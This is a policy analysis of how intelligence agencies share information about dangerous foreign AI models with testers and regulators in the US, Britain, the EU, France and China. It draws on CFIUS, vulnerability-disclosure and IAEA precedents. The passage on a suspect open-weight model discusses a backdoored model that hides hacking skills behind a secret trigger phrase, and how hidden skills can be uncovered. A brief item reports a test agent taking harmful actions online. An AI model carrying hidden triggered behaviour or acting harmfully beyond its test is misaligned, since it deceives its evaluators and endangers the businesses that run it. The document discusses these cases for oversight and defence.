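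British law makes it easier to give information to GCHQ than to get information from it. Under the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, anyone may give an intelligence agency information to help it do its job, even if they had promised to keep it confidential. GCHQ may disclose information only if this serves its own functions or a criminal case. Protecting national security is one of those functions, so GCHQ could legally warn the Institute about a secret foreign model, but it would decide for itself whether to. The Institute can give GCHQ its test results with few legal obstacles, although its private agreements with developers may add some.

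### MI5's new assessment centre

On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre within the service. Constantin (2026) reports in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* that the centre draws on experts from the Institute, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. McCallum said it would "separate the bluster from the realities" and give the government "a single version of the truth", where departments might otherwise offer competing views.

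The centre could solve part of the problem in the hypothetical case of the engineer who reports a secret hacking model. A cleared tester working inside MI5 could read the original report, ask how hard the trials were and judge whether the claim made technical sense. The tester still could not tell most colleagues about it.

Aiming for a single version of the truth is riskier, because it could hide expert disagreement. The American specialists who understood Iraq's aluminium tubes were right to disagree with the CIA, and ministers would want to hear a similar objection from the Institute. The centre needs a way to record dissent, but McCallum hasn't described one in his published remarks.

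It is also unclear how much the centre will study foreign laboratories. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that McCallum spoke of a fourfold increase in threats from hostile states such as Russia, Iran and China. But his examples of AI misuse mostly concerned terrorists, hackers, propaganda and biological weapons. GCHQ and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, are better placed to find out what a company in Hangzhou is building.

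### What the Institute publishes and what it withholds

The Institute publishes comparisons of models and research on safeguards, and in November it published its letter to the prime minister. In the summer of 2026 an AI agent in one of its tests took harmful actions on the real internet. According to *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, the Institute stopped all related work, investigated and published the results. It is now restricting internet access in its tests and monitoring them as they run, partly on the NCSC's advice. An intelligence agency would probably have reported such a failure only in secret.

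In 2024 the Institute said it would publish selected results, leave out commercially sensitive and national security information, and keep its detailed methods confidential so that developers couldn't prepare for the tests. Anything it receives from GCHQ is even harder to obtain, because Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts information that came from the intelligence agencies or relates to them, and officials don't have to weigh the public interest in releasing it. An outsider can't tell whether an omitted result would help criminals, embarrass a company or reveal something about GCHQ.

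The Institute's budget is roughly £60 million a year, far more than CAISI's, so it can afford more specialists. But it can't force any company to give it a model. The government has separately committed £115 million from its defence investment plan to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one on responding to incidents with AI agents.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of legal powers to access models, require incident reports or stop a release. The committee writes that the Institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the public one.

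The Institute also depends on Washington. After the American export order in June cut it off from two Anthropic models, British officials negotiated with AI companies and the US government to keep the Institute's access to new models before release. According to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, they held some of these talks at a gathering of developers hosted by the King, and others around the UN General Assembly. By October the Institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

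A British access law would help with companies that want to sell in Britain, but a Chinese laboratory could ignore a request for access to an unreleased model. The committee points out that most developers of advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction.

GCHQ has the same conflict of interest as the NSA over software flaws. The process it published in 2018 makes disclosure the default, and the NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that settles the hardest cases. This gives the defenders more influence than they would have as advisers, although the chief executive still works for GCHQ. A separate commissioner with access to secret material reviews how the process works.

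### What Parliament can see

De Zoete was due to answer MPs' questions in public on the day McCallum announced his centre at MI5's headquarters. The committee's agenda, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), also lists the Cabinet Office's top civil servant and representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's former chief scientist, who had left to co-found an organisation called Resolution, was another witness. MPs could therefore compare the Institute's answers with his and with those of the companies it tests.

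The Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the intelligence agencies. The prime minister nominates its nine members and Parliament appoints them. It can examine secret material from MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and it covers parts of the Cabinet Office such as the Joint Intelligence Organisation. But ministers can refuse to give it sensitive information, including details of sources and operations. The committee can normally examine an operation only after the operation has ended. The prime minister sees its reports before publication and can require it to remove passages.

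The 2013 Act that gives the committee these powers predates the Institute by ten years and doesn't name it. The committee can presumably ask GCHQ what it told the Institute about a Chinese model, but its right to ask the Institute what it did with the information is less clear. This is an inference from the Act. Ministers could remove the doubt by adding the Institute to the memorandum that lists the committee's other subjects.

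### The European Union's regulator has no spies

The EU AI Office has legal powers that the British testers lack, but much less access to intelligence. The EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. A second treaty lets governments refuse to supply information if disclosing it would harm their essential security interests.

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a Chinese company offers the same model to European customers and to the Chinese army, the model's use is not exclusively military, so the Act still applies to the European sales.

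The Office can learn about a dangerous foreign model in several ways, each with a weakness.

| Article | How the Office could learn of a threat | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | A developer reports that its model has reached the Act's threshold for "systemic risk" | Relies on the developer's honesty |
| 55 | The developer of such a model reports a serious incident | The harm has already happened |
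| 87 | An insider reports a breach | EU law can't protect an engineer in Hangzhou |
| 89 | A company that builds products on the model complains | The company knows only the version it uses |
| 90 | A panel of independent scientists sends a "qualified alert" | The panel has no right to secret intelligence |
| 91, 92 | The Office demands documents or tests the model itself | It first needs a reason to investigate, and the developer may not cooperate |

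If the Office confirms the danger, the Commission can use Article 93 to require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither measure would remove copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

Article 90 may be the most important route for Chinese models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each token and each parameter that the model uses to process it. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

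6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the threshold, so V3 would not have been presumed to pose a systemic risk under the Act. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, and an alert from the scientists could lead it to do so. The scientists would need to describe the facts and give reasons, and they could use published test results such as those from CAISI and the British institute.

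Nothing in the table would work well for the engineer's secret model. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A foreign company that never offered the model in Europe would have no obligations to the Office.

### What European intelligence bodies could pass on

The EU's main intelligence body is the Intelligence and Situation Centre (INTCEN), part of its diplomatic service. It has no agents abroad and intercepts no messages. Its analysts combine open sources, satellite images and whatever national intelligence services choose to send, and a matching unit does the same for the EU's military staff. They write mainly for the EU's foreign policy chief, the member states and senior Commission officials.

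The Commission's security rules would let an AI Office official read an INTCEN report if the official had a need to know. Reports above the lowest classification level would also require a security clearance, for which national authorities vet the official. The service that supplied the information could also limit who received it. No public document shows that INTCEN has sent the Office an assessment of a foreign AI model. If such an assessment exists, it probably went first to senior Commission officials, who are INTCEN's usual readers.

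In a 2024 report for the Commission, Sauli Niinistö, a former president of Finland, recommended that the EU develop a full intelligence cooperation service. A year later the Commission confirmed that it was planning a small intelligence unit under its president. The unit could make it easier to warn the AI Office, but it would still depend for most secrets on national services, which have little reason to share their best sources with 26 other governments.

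Secret evidence would also be hard to use against a company. In 2013 the EU's highest court ruled in favour of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because it suspected him of supporting terrorism. The court held that judges must be able to check the evidence, and that if the authorities won't show it to them, the judges must decide using only what they have seen. A developer whose model the Commission withdrew because of an intelligence report could make a similar argument.

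Member states found a way round this problem with Chinese telecoms equipment. In 2019 each government assessed the risks to its own 5G networks, presumably with help from its intelligence services, and the EU combined the results in a public report that revealed no sources. Governments could do the same for foreign AI models through the AI Board, where every member state has a seat. The AI Office could then use their conclusions to decide what to test, but it couldn't justify a ban without seeing the evidence.

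France already brings testers and security officials together. In January 2025 it created INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security, by linking existing organisations, including a computing research institute, a measurement laboratory and the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry jointly steer INESIA. ANSSI protects networks but doesn't spy on foreign ones, so it has less to gain from keeping a flaw secret than GCHQ or the NSA does.

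### China's public warnings and private channels

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) has been unusually public for an intelligence service. In 2023 it opened an account on the social network WeChat, where it regularly warns Chinese citizens about foreign spies. In August 2025 it wrote that if 0.01% of the text used to train a model were false, the model's harmful output would rise by 11.2%. The figure appears to come from American research on medical misinformation, so it may not apply to all models. Another post described a researcher who leaked secrets by pasting experimental results into an AI writing tool.

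These warnings contain advice on how to behave, but they usually omit the names, dates and technical evidence that outsiders would need to check them. They also reveal almost nothing about how advanced the MSS thinks foreign AI is. A think tank linked to the ministry, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, openly studies American policy. China has published no equivalent of the American memorandum that makes foreign AI a collection priority, but it very probably has such a priority anyway, judging by how much its leaders care about AI.

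The Cyberspace Administration of China mainly regulates AI at home. Its 2023 rules on generative AI, issued with six other bodies, require companies to pass a security assessment before they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. A 2024 technical standard sets out the tests. A company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and when reviewers sample at least 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a separate list of those it should not answer.

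The first category of risk in the standard is content that violates "core socialist values". A model that avoids forbidden political subjects could pass and still be very good at breaking into networks. The regulator publishes the names of approved services (346 by March 2025) but not their scores. The rules also exempt models that companies develop but don't offer to the public in China, so an unreleased hacking model could escape this assessment much as it would escape the EU's. State-backed researchers fill part of the gap. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has published tests of Chinese and foreign models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

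The best evidence of how Chinese regulators and spies work together concerns software flaws. Since September 2021, a rule issued by the Cyberspace Administration and two other bodies has required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that the ministry's system passes these reports to organisations including part of the MSS. American and British companies can also tell intelligence agencies about flaws, but no general law requires them to do so within two days.

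No public document shows that AI security assessments reach the MSS in the same way. It is reasonable to suspect that they can, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. If so, a Chinese company would have to assume that anything it told its regulator might also reach the MSS.

Communist Party control makes open conflict between China's regulator and the Ministry of State Security (MSS) unlikely. Xi Jinping chairs the party commissions for both cyberspace and national security, so he can settle their disputes without a court or a public hearing. A Chinese tester who thought the MSS was exaggerating an American threat could hardly publish a report saying so.

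The Cyberspace Administration alone issued the first draft of China's 2023 AI rules, which would have required companies to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate. After companies and scholars objected, the final version required only effective measures to improve the data, and economic and science ministries joined in issuing it. Party officials who want fast growth can therefore weaken a regulator that wants tight control. Security officials can also restrict researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets.

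Under the Chinese arrangement, warnings probably reach the leadership quickly, because nobody has to negotiate with an independent regulator. The arrangement also leaves few people who could say publicly that a warning was wrong. Outsiders don't know how often this leads to mistakes, because China publishes neither its assessments of foreign AI nor any record of their accuracy.

| | Where testing sits | Who has secret information | Who publishes | Who oversees |
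|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSA for the classified cyber benchmark; CAISI for other tests | Intelligence agencies; civilian officials with clearance and a need-to-know | CAISI, though it has issued no model reports since July 2026 | Intelligence committees for the NSA; other committees of Congress for CAISI |
| Britain | AI Security Institute, in the Cabinet Office | GCHQ, MI5 and MI6; some cleared Institute staff | The Institute and the NCSC | Intelligence and Security Committee for the agencies; Commons committees for the Institute |
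| European Union | AI Office, with help from independent experts | National services; INTCEN has what they send it | The Commission, including a list of models with systemic risk | European Parliament and EU courts for the Office; national bodies for the services |
| France | INESIA's member organisations | French intelligence services; the defence and security secretariat | INESIA's members | The prime minister; a parliamentary delegation for the intelligence services |
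| China | Companies and the Cyberspace Administration; state-backed laboratories | The MSS, the military and party leaders | The Cyberspace Administration (approved services), the MSS (warnings), laboratories (some tests) | The Communist Party |

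## Rules for passing intelligence to civilian decision-makers

The US government has two long-standing procedures for using secret intelligence in decisions that civilian departments help to make. One covers foreign investment and the other software flaws. Both have deadlines, a fixed membership and some published figures, though officials did not design them for AI.

### The committee that reviews foreign investment

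The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines whether foreign investments in American businesses endanger national security. The Treasury chairs it, and its other regular members are six departments and two White House offices. Under the law that governs it, which is in the U.S. Code, a case goes through these steps:

1. The companies file a notice of their deal. Most filings are voluntary, but companies want clearance because the government will then rarely reopen the deal.
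2. Within 30 days of the committee's accepting the notice, the DNI delivers an analysis of any threat. It must include the views of all the intelligence agencies concerned and identify known gaps in their collection.
3. The committee finishes its review within 45 days. It can then investigate for another 45, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances.
4. The committee clears the deal, with or without conditions, or refers it to the president, who has 15 days to decide.
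5. The committee sends the DNI's analysis to the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress.

The DNI belongs to the committee but has no vote, and "shall serve no policy role" beyond providing analysis. The other members must leave the DNI free to write that analysis independently. If a deal would affect the agencies' own operations, the DNI can describe those effects in a separate document. The same separation would be useful for AI. If the NSA hoped to use a foreign model for its own spying, it could tell the committee so without mixing that interest into its estimate of the threat.

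In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS gives these figures:

| Outcome in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Short declarations assessed | 140 |
| Full notices reviewed | 207 |
| Notices that went on to an investigation | 114 |
| Notices withdrawn | 61, of which companies refiled 51 |
| Notices cleared with conditions | 15 |
| Presidential decisions | 2 |

CFIUS cleared 67% of transactions within the first deadline, which is 30 days for declarations and 45 for notices. But withdrawing and refiling a notice starts a new 45-day review, and companies did this with about a quarter of notices. Gaps in government funding also paused the deadlines for more than 120 days in total.

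The published figures don't show how often the DNI's analysis arrived late or proved wrong. The intelligence committees could find out, because they receive every full analysis once the case is over.

Politics can still influence the decision even though the DNI has no vote. In January 2025 President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel, after CFIUS failed to agree. Five months later President Trump allowed the deal with conditions.

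The courts have limited how much the committee can keep from companies. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that had bought wind farm projects near a US Navy site, had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it. The government could still withhold the classified evidence.

CFIUS can't review a foreign AI model that Americans download, because nobody is investing in an American business. A similar committee for AI would also need a different trigger for its reviews, since no company files a notice when it posts a model's weights online. CAISI could open a case on every foreign model that passes a published number of downloads, and the DNI would then have to give it an analysis of each one.

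This would solve a problem with the present rules, under which CAISI can't request a report it doesn't know exists. It would also protect sources, because a request sent for every popular model doesn't reveal which one the agencies suspect. And if the DNI had to name the gaps in collection, CAISI would learn much more from an answer such as "We have no evidence of a threat, and no source inside the company" than from getting no answer.

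The ban on a policy role would be harder to copy at present. Jay Clayton, the DNI, also leads the task force that coordinates federal AI policy. Under a rule like the one for CFIUS, he would have to stay out of decisions on foreign models or give up leading the task force.

### The process for secret software flaws

When an agency finds a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) lets other agencies argue over whether to disclose it or keep it for spying. "Equities" here means what each agency has at stake. The US government created the process in 2010, kept it secret until 2014, and published a revised charter in November 2017.

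The board that runs the process sits under the National Security Council. EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017) lists the NSA, the CIA, the FBI, the DNI's office, the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the White House budget office among its members. A flaw goes to the board if it is newly discovered and not publicly known, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*.

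Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the government's timetable for deciding whether to disclose a flaw. The agency that found the flaw sends a description and a recommendation to the secretariat, which has one business day to notify the other agencies. They have five days to respond, and if they can't agree, the board votes. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to tell the maker. Otherwise the flaw stays secret until the board reviews it the following year. If criminals or foreign spies start using the flaw in the meantime, members have one business day to reconsider.

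The 2017 charter favours disclosing a flaw unless an agency has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. The charter groups the board's questions under defence; intelligence and law enforcement; commerce; and relations with other countries. Members consider how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw and what level of access it would give them, Gizmodo reported.

The public got its first specific figures in early 2025, when Senator Ron Wyden released the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new and ten were flaws from an earlier year that the board had reconsidered. The agencies don't track how many of the 39 the makers then fixed.

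The document also omits how many flaws the government kept. Officials used to claim that they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. The board disclosed 29 flaws from new cases in 2023, so it would have kept about three if that rate still held, or 29 if it disclosed only half.

Critics argue that the NSA has too much influence. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), the agency serves as the secretariat, so its staff prepare agendas, manage the flow of information and keep records. Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 the NSA reviewed the flaws it had found without properly involving the other agencies. An aide to Wyden complained that the public still can't tell how often agencies that attack networks outvote those that defend them.

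The process also exempts flaws that agencies bought under a nondisclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under a formal understanding. Agencies only have to report that they left these flaws out.

The early history supports the critics, but there is less evidence that the NSA dominates the process now. Running the secretariat doesn't give it an extra vote, and in 2017 a White House official led the board. The ten reconsidered flaws show that decisions to keep a flaw secret are not always final, although the agencies may have given up those flaws because they were no longer useful. Publishing how the votes split would help settle the argument without identifying any flaws.

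Any administration could also rewrite the rules "with the stroke of a pen", as a critic quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) pointed out. Congress has since written into law only the duty to report to the intelligence committees.

In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey of Columbia University and Daniel argue that AI will find so many flaws that the process has to change. A board that gives its members five days to consider each flaw could hardly do so for thousands.

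For intelligence on foreign AI, the most useful part to copy is the requirement to justify secrecy. An agency that wants to keep a flaw secret has to defend that choice to departments that want to disclose it, and again every year. The CIA doesn't have to justify withholding a report on a foreign model from CAISI unless somebody asks for the report.

### Proposals for testing AI

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes adding outside assessors to the Executive Order 14409 system as a check on the NSA's director, who helps set the threshold and also applies it. The assessors would be federally funded research centres, non-profit laboratories that work mainly for government departments. She suggests four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by MITRE.

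Under her plan, the agencies would write the classified benchmark as they do now. The Pentagon would then assign one of the centres to test a model in isolation and keep full logs. The centre would report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it doesn't, or that the result is undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the final decision, but the centre's results would have to be on file first.

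Liu estimates that the centres would need $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that to run 15 to 30 evaluations annually. After the first year, that is about $0.7–3.3 million per evaluation. The work would take 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1% of what Congress allows the Pentagon to buy from such centres.

The Federation of American Scientists' memo rejects CAISI as the assessor partly because it lacks the money and staff to finish evaluations in 30 days. This objection is weak because the plan would cost two to five times CAISI's $10 million budget every year, and Congress could give that money to CAISI instead. Liu's other reason is more realistic. The order keeps the work among national security agencies, and she doubts they would give any of it to a body that deals with the public.

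The centres would be independent of AI companies but not of the government, because the Pentagon would pay for the evaluations and is the NSA's parent department. Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but thinks they would be a large improvement. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* suggests a new centre under the Commerce Department, which would not depend on the Pentagon but would take longer to set up.

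Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models. A partner would have to:

- serve a specific function in critical infrastructure
- be able to protect the model
- produce a public benefit that matches its commercial advantage
- keep records of how it uses the model

She puts the cost at $2.5 million, plus less than $1 million a year for revisions. As a warning, she cites an earlier CISA partnership with industry that never published its criteria and drew its first members largely from the biggest cloud and security companies. Agencies could use the same criteria to decide which hospitals and power companies to tell first about a dangerous foreign model.

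In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) is mainly concerned about secrecy over the rules. She accepts that the tests should stay classified, but wants the government to publish the categories of dangerous capability, the standard of evidence and how the NSA's director reaches a decision. She points to export controls, under which the government has long published limits such as encryption key length while keeping its assessment methods secret.

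De Mooy would also set a maximum length for reviews. If a review exceeded it, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Developers would get written reasons and could appeal to another authority. The public would get annual figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress.

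Another option is to put security-cleared staff inside CAISI, the civilian tester. The Treasury did something similar in 2025, when it set up an office of scientists, engineers and data specialists to help investigate foreign investments. MI5's new centre in Britain instead brings testers into an intelligence service. Cleared staff at CAISI would report to a civilian director but would still depend on the agencies for intelligence.

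Several bills would give Congress more information. According to De Mooy, the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. The Congressional Research Service describes a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which includes transparency rules and security testing, and a House bill that would require evaluations of some models before release. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

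### A suspect open-weight model

Suppose thousands of American businesses run an open-weight coding model from a Chinese company. An employee there tells a CIA officer that the model has strong hacking skills but shows them only if a prompt contains a certain four-word phrase. CAISI has already tested the model and found nothing unusual. The claim is technically plausible, since in 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models with hidden triggers and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove them.

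Testers who don't know the phrase have almost no chance of guessing it. If each word could be any of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possible phrases, and at a million prompts a day it would take about 27 million years to try them all. With the phrase, one engineer could check the claim in an afternoon. But perhaps only six people at the company know it, so the CIA would leave it out of any tearline.

CAISI may be able to check the claim without the phrase, because it has the model's weights. In experiments, researchers have hidden a model's skills behind a password and then often recovered them with a small amount of further training. A cleared CAISI employee could ask colleagues to try this on every popular open-weight model without explaining why. The colleagues would have to check that the training uncovered an existing skill rather than taught a new one, for instance by giving similar models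 the same training. If they found a hidden skill, CAISI could publish the result as its own.

The table shows how each arrangement would handle the case. All except the present rules would need some changes to cover a foreign open-weight model.

| Arrangement | Who learns what, and when | Who decides | Main weakness here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | The CIA's chosen readers, at once; CAISI perhaps never | The CIA decides whether to share | No deadline for telling CAISI |
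| Committee like CFIUS | Member departments get the DNI's analysis within 30 days; the intelligence committees get it at the end | A civilian chair and the other voting members, or the president | 45 to 120 days, while people keep downloading the model |
| Board like the VEP | Member agencies get a description of the finding after one business day | The board, by vote if necessary | The NSA may want to keep the trigger for its own use |
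| Outside assessor (Liu) | The Pentagon and the NSA get a classified report when testing ends | The NSA's director | Without the phrase, the result may be "undetermined" |
| Published rules (De Mooy) | Everyone knows the categories in advance and learns of any restriction promptly | The NSA's director, subject to appeal | The company could demand reasons that point to the source |
| Cleared staff at CAISI | Two or three people, within days if the CIA agrees | CAISI's director decides whether to publish test results | They know only what the CIA passes on |
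| Duty to notify Congress | Congressional leaders and committees, after a serious incident | Congress can hold hearings or legislate | A suspicion is not an incident |

The VEP would need the largest change. It assumes that the software's maker wants to fix the flaw, but here the maker put the trigger there. Telling the company would achieve nothing and might expose the employee. The board would instead have to inform the businesses that use the model and the websites that host it.

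The NSA could also find the phrase useful, since foreign organisations run the same model. If the board sided with the NSA, American businesses might hear nothing about it for at least a year. If an allied government had supplied the phrase under a formal understanding, the case would not have to go to the board.

No arrangement can recall the copies people have already downloaded. The Commerce Department may be able to restrict further use. In 2024 it used its powers over foreign technology to ban US sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Lawyers could dispute whether those powers cover a free download.

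Delay therefore lets a suspect model spread. If people download it 20,000 times a day, a 45-day review allows another 900,000 downloads. CFIUS can act to reduce risks before it finishes a case, and did so for two notices in 2025. A committee for AI could likewise ask federal departments to stop using a suspect model while it investigated. The committee would need a reason it could state publicly, such as unexplained results in further tests, because otherwise the company might start looking for an informant.

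Sharing the report more widely increases the risk of a leak. Suppose each reader has a 0.2% chance of leaking it, by accident or on purpose. Two cleared testers would add about 0.4 percentage points to the risk. A committee of nine departments and offices with five readers each would add about 9 points. That would be a high risk to take for a report the CIA's analysts think is probably wrong, but it might be acceptable if a second source confirmed the report.

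The assessor may also come to depend on the agencies it is supposed to check. A research centre that wants more Pentagon contracts has a reason to agree with the NSA, and CAISI's cleared staff might avoid criticising the CIA for fear of losing access. One safeguard would be to publish how often the assessor and the deciding agency disagree. An honest assessor that disagreed in 10% of cases would have only about a 4% chance of never disagreeing in 30 independent evaluations.

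For this model, cleared staff at CAISI would offer the best balance of speed and safety. They could start further training within days and produce evidence that anyone with the weights could check. But the CIA would first have to tell them about the report, so CAISI would also need its own version of the CFIUS rule, which requires the DNI to deliver an analysis by a fixed date.

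## Giving intelligence to international inspectors

If governments agree to limit advanced AI, they will probably want inspectors to check that everyone complies. International inspectors would need help from intelligence agencies, but an agency would find them harder to trust than CAISI because the inspectors would come from many countries, perhaps including the one under suspicion.

Inspectors mostly visit places that a state has declared. They could count the chips in a declared data centre, but somebody would have to tell them if a disused factory nearby held another 20,000. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, calls the strengths of inspectors and intelligence agencies complementary. States let inspectors onto their sites because they regard the inspectors as legitimate, while intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of cheating.

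After the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, found that Iraq had hidden a huge nuclear weapons programme from its inspectors. According to *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012), the IAEA has since supplemented its own inspections with more information from others. Most of that information is public, but some comes from intelligence agencies.

### The disclosure dilemma

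A government that catches another country breaking an agreement may want to expose it, but publishing the evidence can reveal how the government got it. *Secrets in Global Governance*, by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, calls this a "disclosure dilemma". They recount that in the 1990s Germany released drone photographs as evidence of war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, and Serbian leaders then went back to destroy the mass graves.

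Governments often keep such intelligence secret. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials knew that publicity would help other countries to act, but they withheld the evidence.

A government could publish its conclusion without the evidence, but other countries could not check it and would know that the accuser had an interest in the outcome. Sharing the evidence only with allies may not be enough. Carnegie and Carson give the example of the IAEA's board, where the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need votes from Ghana and Estonia.

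Their solution is an international body that can keep secrets. Its staff store the evidence securely, its experts compare it with other sources, and it publishes a conclusion without the sensitive details. Almost half of the international organisations in their data have some procedure for handling confidential information. The secrecy doesn't have to be perfect. One official told them that member states expected a few governments to hack into some of the organisation's systems, but those systems still kept the material from nearly everyone else.

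Governments still choose which intelligence to share, and Carnegie and Carson expect them to inform on rivals and protect their friends. An AI inspectorate that depended on American intelligence would probably learn a lot about Chinese laboratories and very little about American ones.

### Did secrecy help the IAEA?

The IAEA improved its protection of intelligence after the Cold War. Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, gathered new data on when governments had given the agency intelligence, and analysed the full set of nuclear proliferation cases. They found that governments shared more intelligence after the reforms than before, and that there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

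In February 1993, in an early example of intelligence sharing, the IAEA showed its board American satellite photographs of what looked like hidden waste stores at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex.

The result on sharing is easier to believe than the result on facilities, because governments would have had little reason to give the IAEA more secrets if they didn't trust it to keep them. The number of suspected facilities could have fallen for other reasons. The Cold War had ended, many states gave inspectors wider rights of access from 1997, and some states may have become better at hiding their facilities. Carnegie and Carson control for many such influences, but it is hard to separate them all when the reforms happened in one organisation during a period of great change.

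### How inspectors checked claims about Iran and Syria

In 2005 the IAEA learned of more than a thousand pages of documents that a member state had obtained about Iran. The documents described tests of high explosives and work to fit a new payload into a missile. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) explains how its staff checked the documents. They met several times with the country that had supplied them, and asked what forensic tests it had done and where the information came from. They also compared the documents with satellite images, material from more than ten other countries, and interviews with people who had been involved in the work.

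In 2008 the IAEA showed Iran some of the material. In a 117-page assessment, Iran confirmed some names, places and organisations but called the documents forgeries. The IAEA concluded that the information was "overall, credible" and that Iran had run a structured programme of weapons-related work until the end of 2003. Documents that Israeli agents took from Tehran in 2018 supported this conclusion, although Iran disputed those too.

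The IAEA's checks were thorough, but material from ten countries isn't necessarily ten independent confirmations, because intelligence agencies trade reports with one another. Hibbs adds that governments often degrade photographs before handing them over, which makes them harder to authenticate. He describes a 2012 leak in which officials from a country critical of Iran gave the Associated Press a page of nuclear calculations that he thinks the IAEA had probably already seen. A government that supplies intelligence can therefore damage an inspectorate's reputation for secrecy even if the inspectors say nothing.

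Governments shared their intelligence on Syria with the IAEA too late. Israel bombed a building near Deir ez-Zor in September 2007, before the IAEA had a chance to inspect it, and by the end of October Syria had cleared or covered the ruins. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) expresses regret at both the bombing and the delay in sharing intelligence.

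Inspectors got into the site in June 2008. Syria said the building had been for missiles, so they looked for evidence that could distinguish a missile building from a reactor:

- The building's dimensions in commercial satellite images matched those of a North Korean reactor.
- Two governments supplied pictures of the bombed interior. The IAEA bought a separate radar image, which agreed with them as far as its resolution allowed.
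- The site's pumps could have cooled a 25-megawatt reactor, and a missile building would not have needed them.
- Samples contained particles of processed uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli bombs. The IAEA thought this unlikely because of the particles' shape and distribution.

In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, but said it knew too little to judge three other sites that might be connected.

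The fall of Bashar al-Assad's government eventually gave inspectors better evidence. In July 2026, Syria's new government told the IAEA about a store of nuclear material (Hürriyet Daily News, *Watchdog finds ‘tons’ of nuclear material in Syria*). Inspectors found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, including 55 tons of fuel rods (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*). The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor had been nearly complete (Al-Monitor, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, 2026). The 2011 assessment was right about the building, but inspectors gained access to the uranium only when a new government chose to report it.

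The IAEA has also rejected intelligence. In early 2003 the United States gave it documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. IAEA staff quickly found that they were forged. One letter carried the name of a minister who had left office years before its date. The IAEA reported this to the UN Security Council on 7 March, but the United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later.

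### Spying under cover of inspections in Iraq

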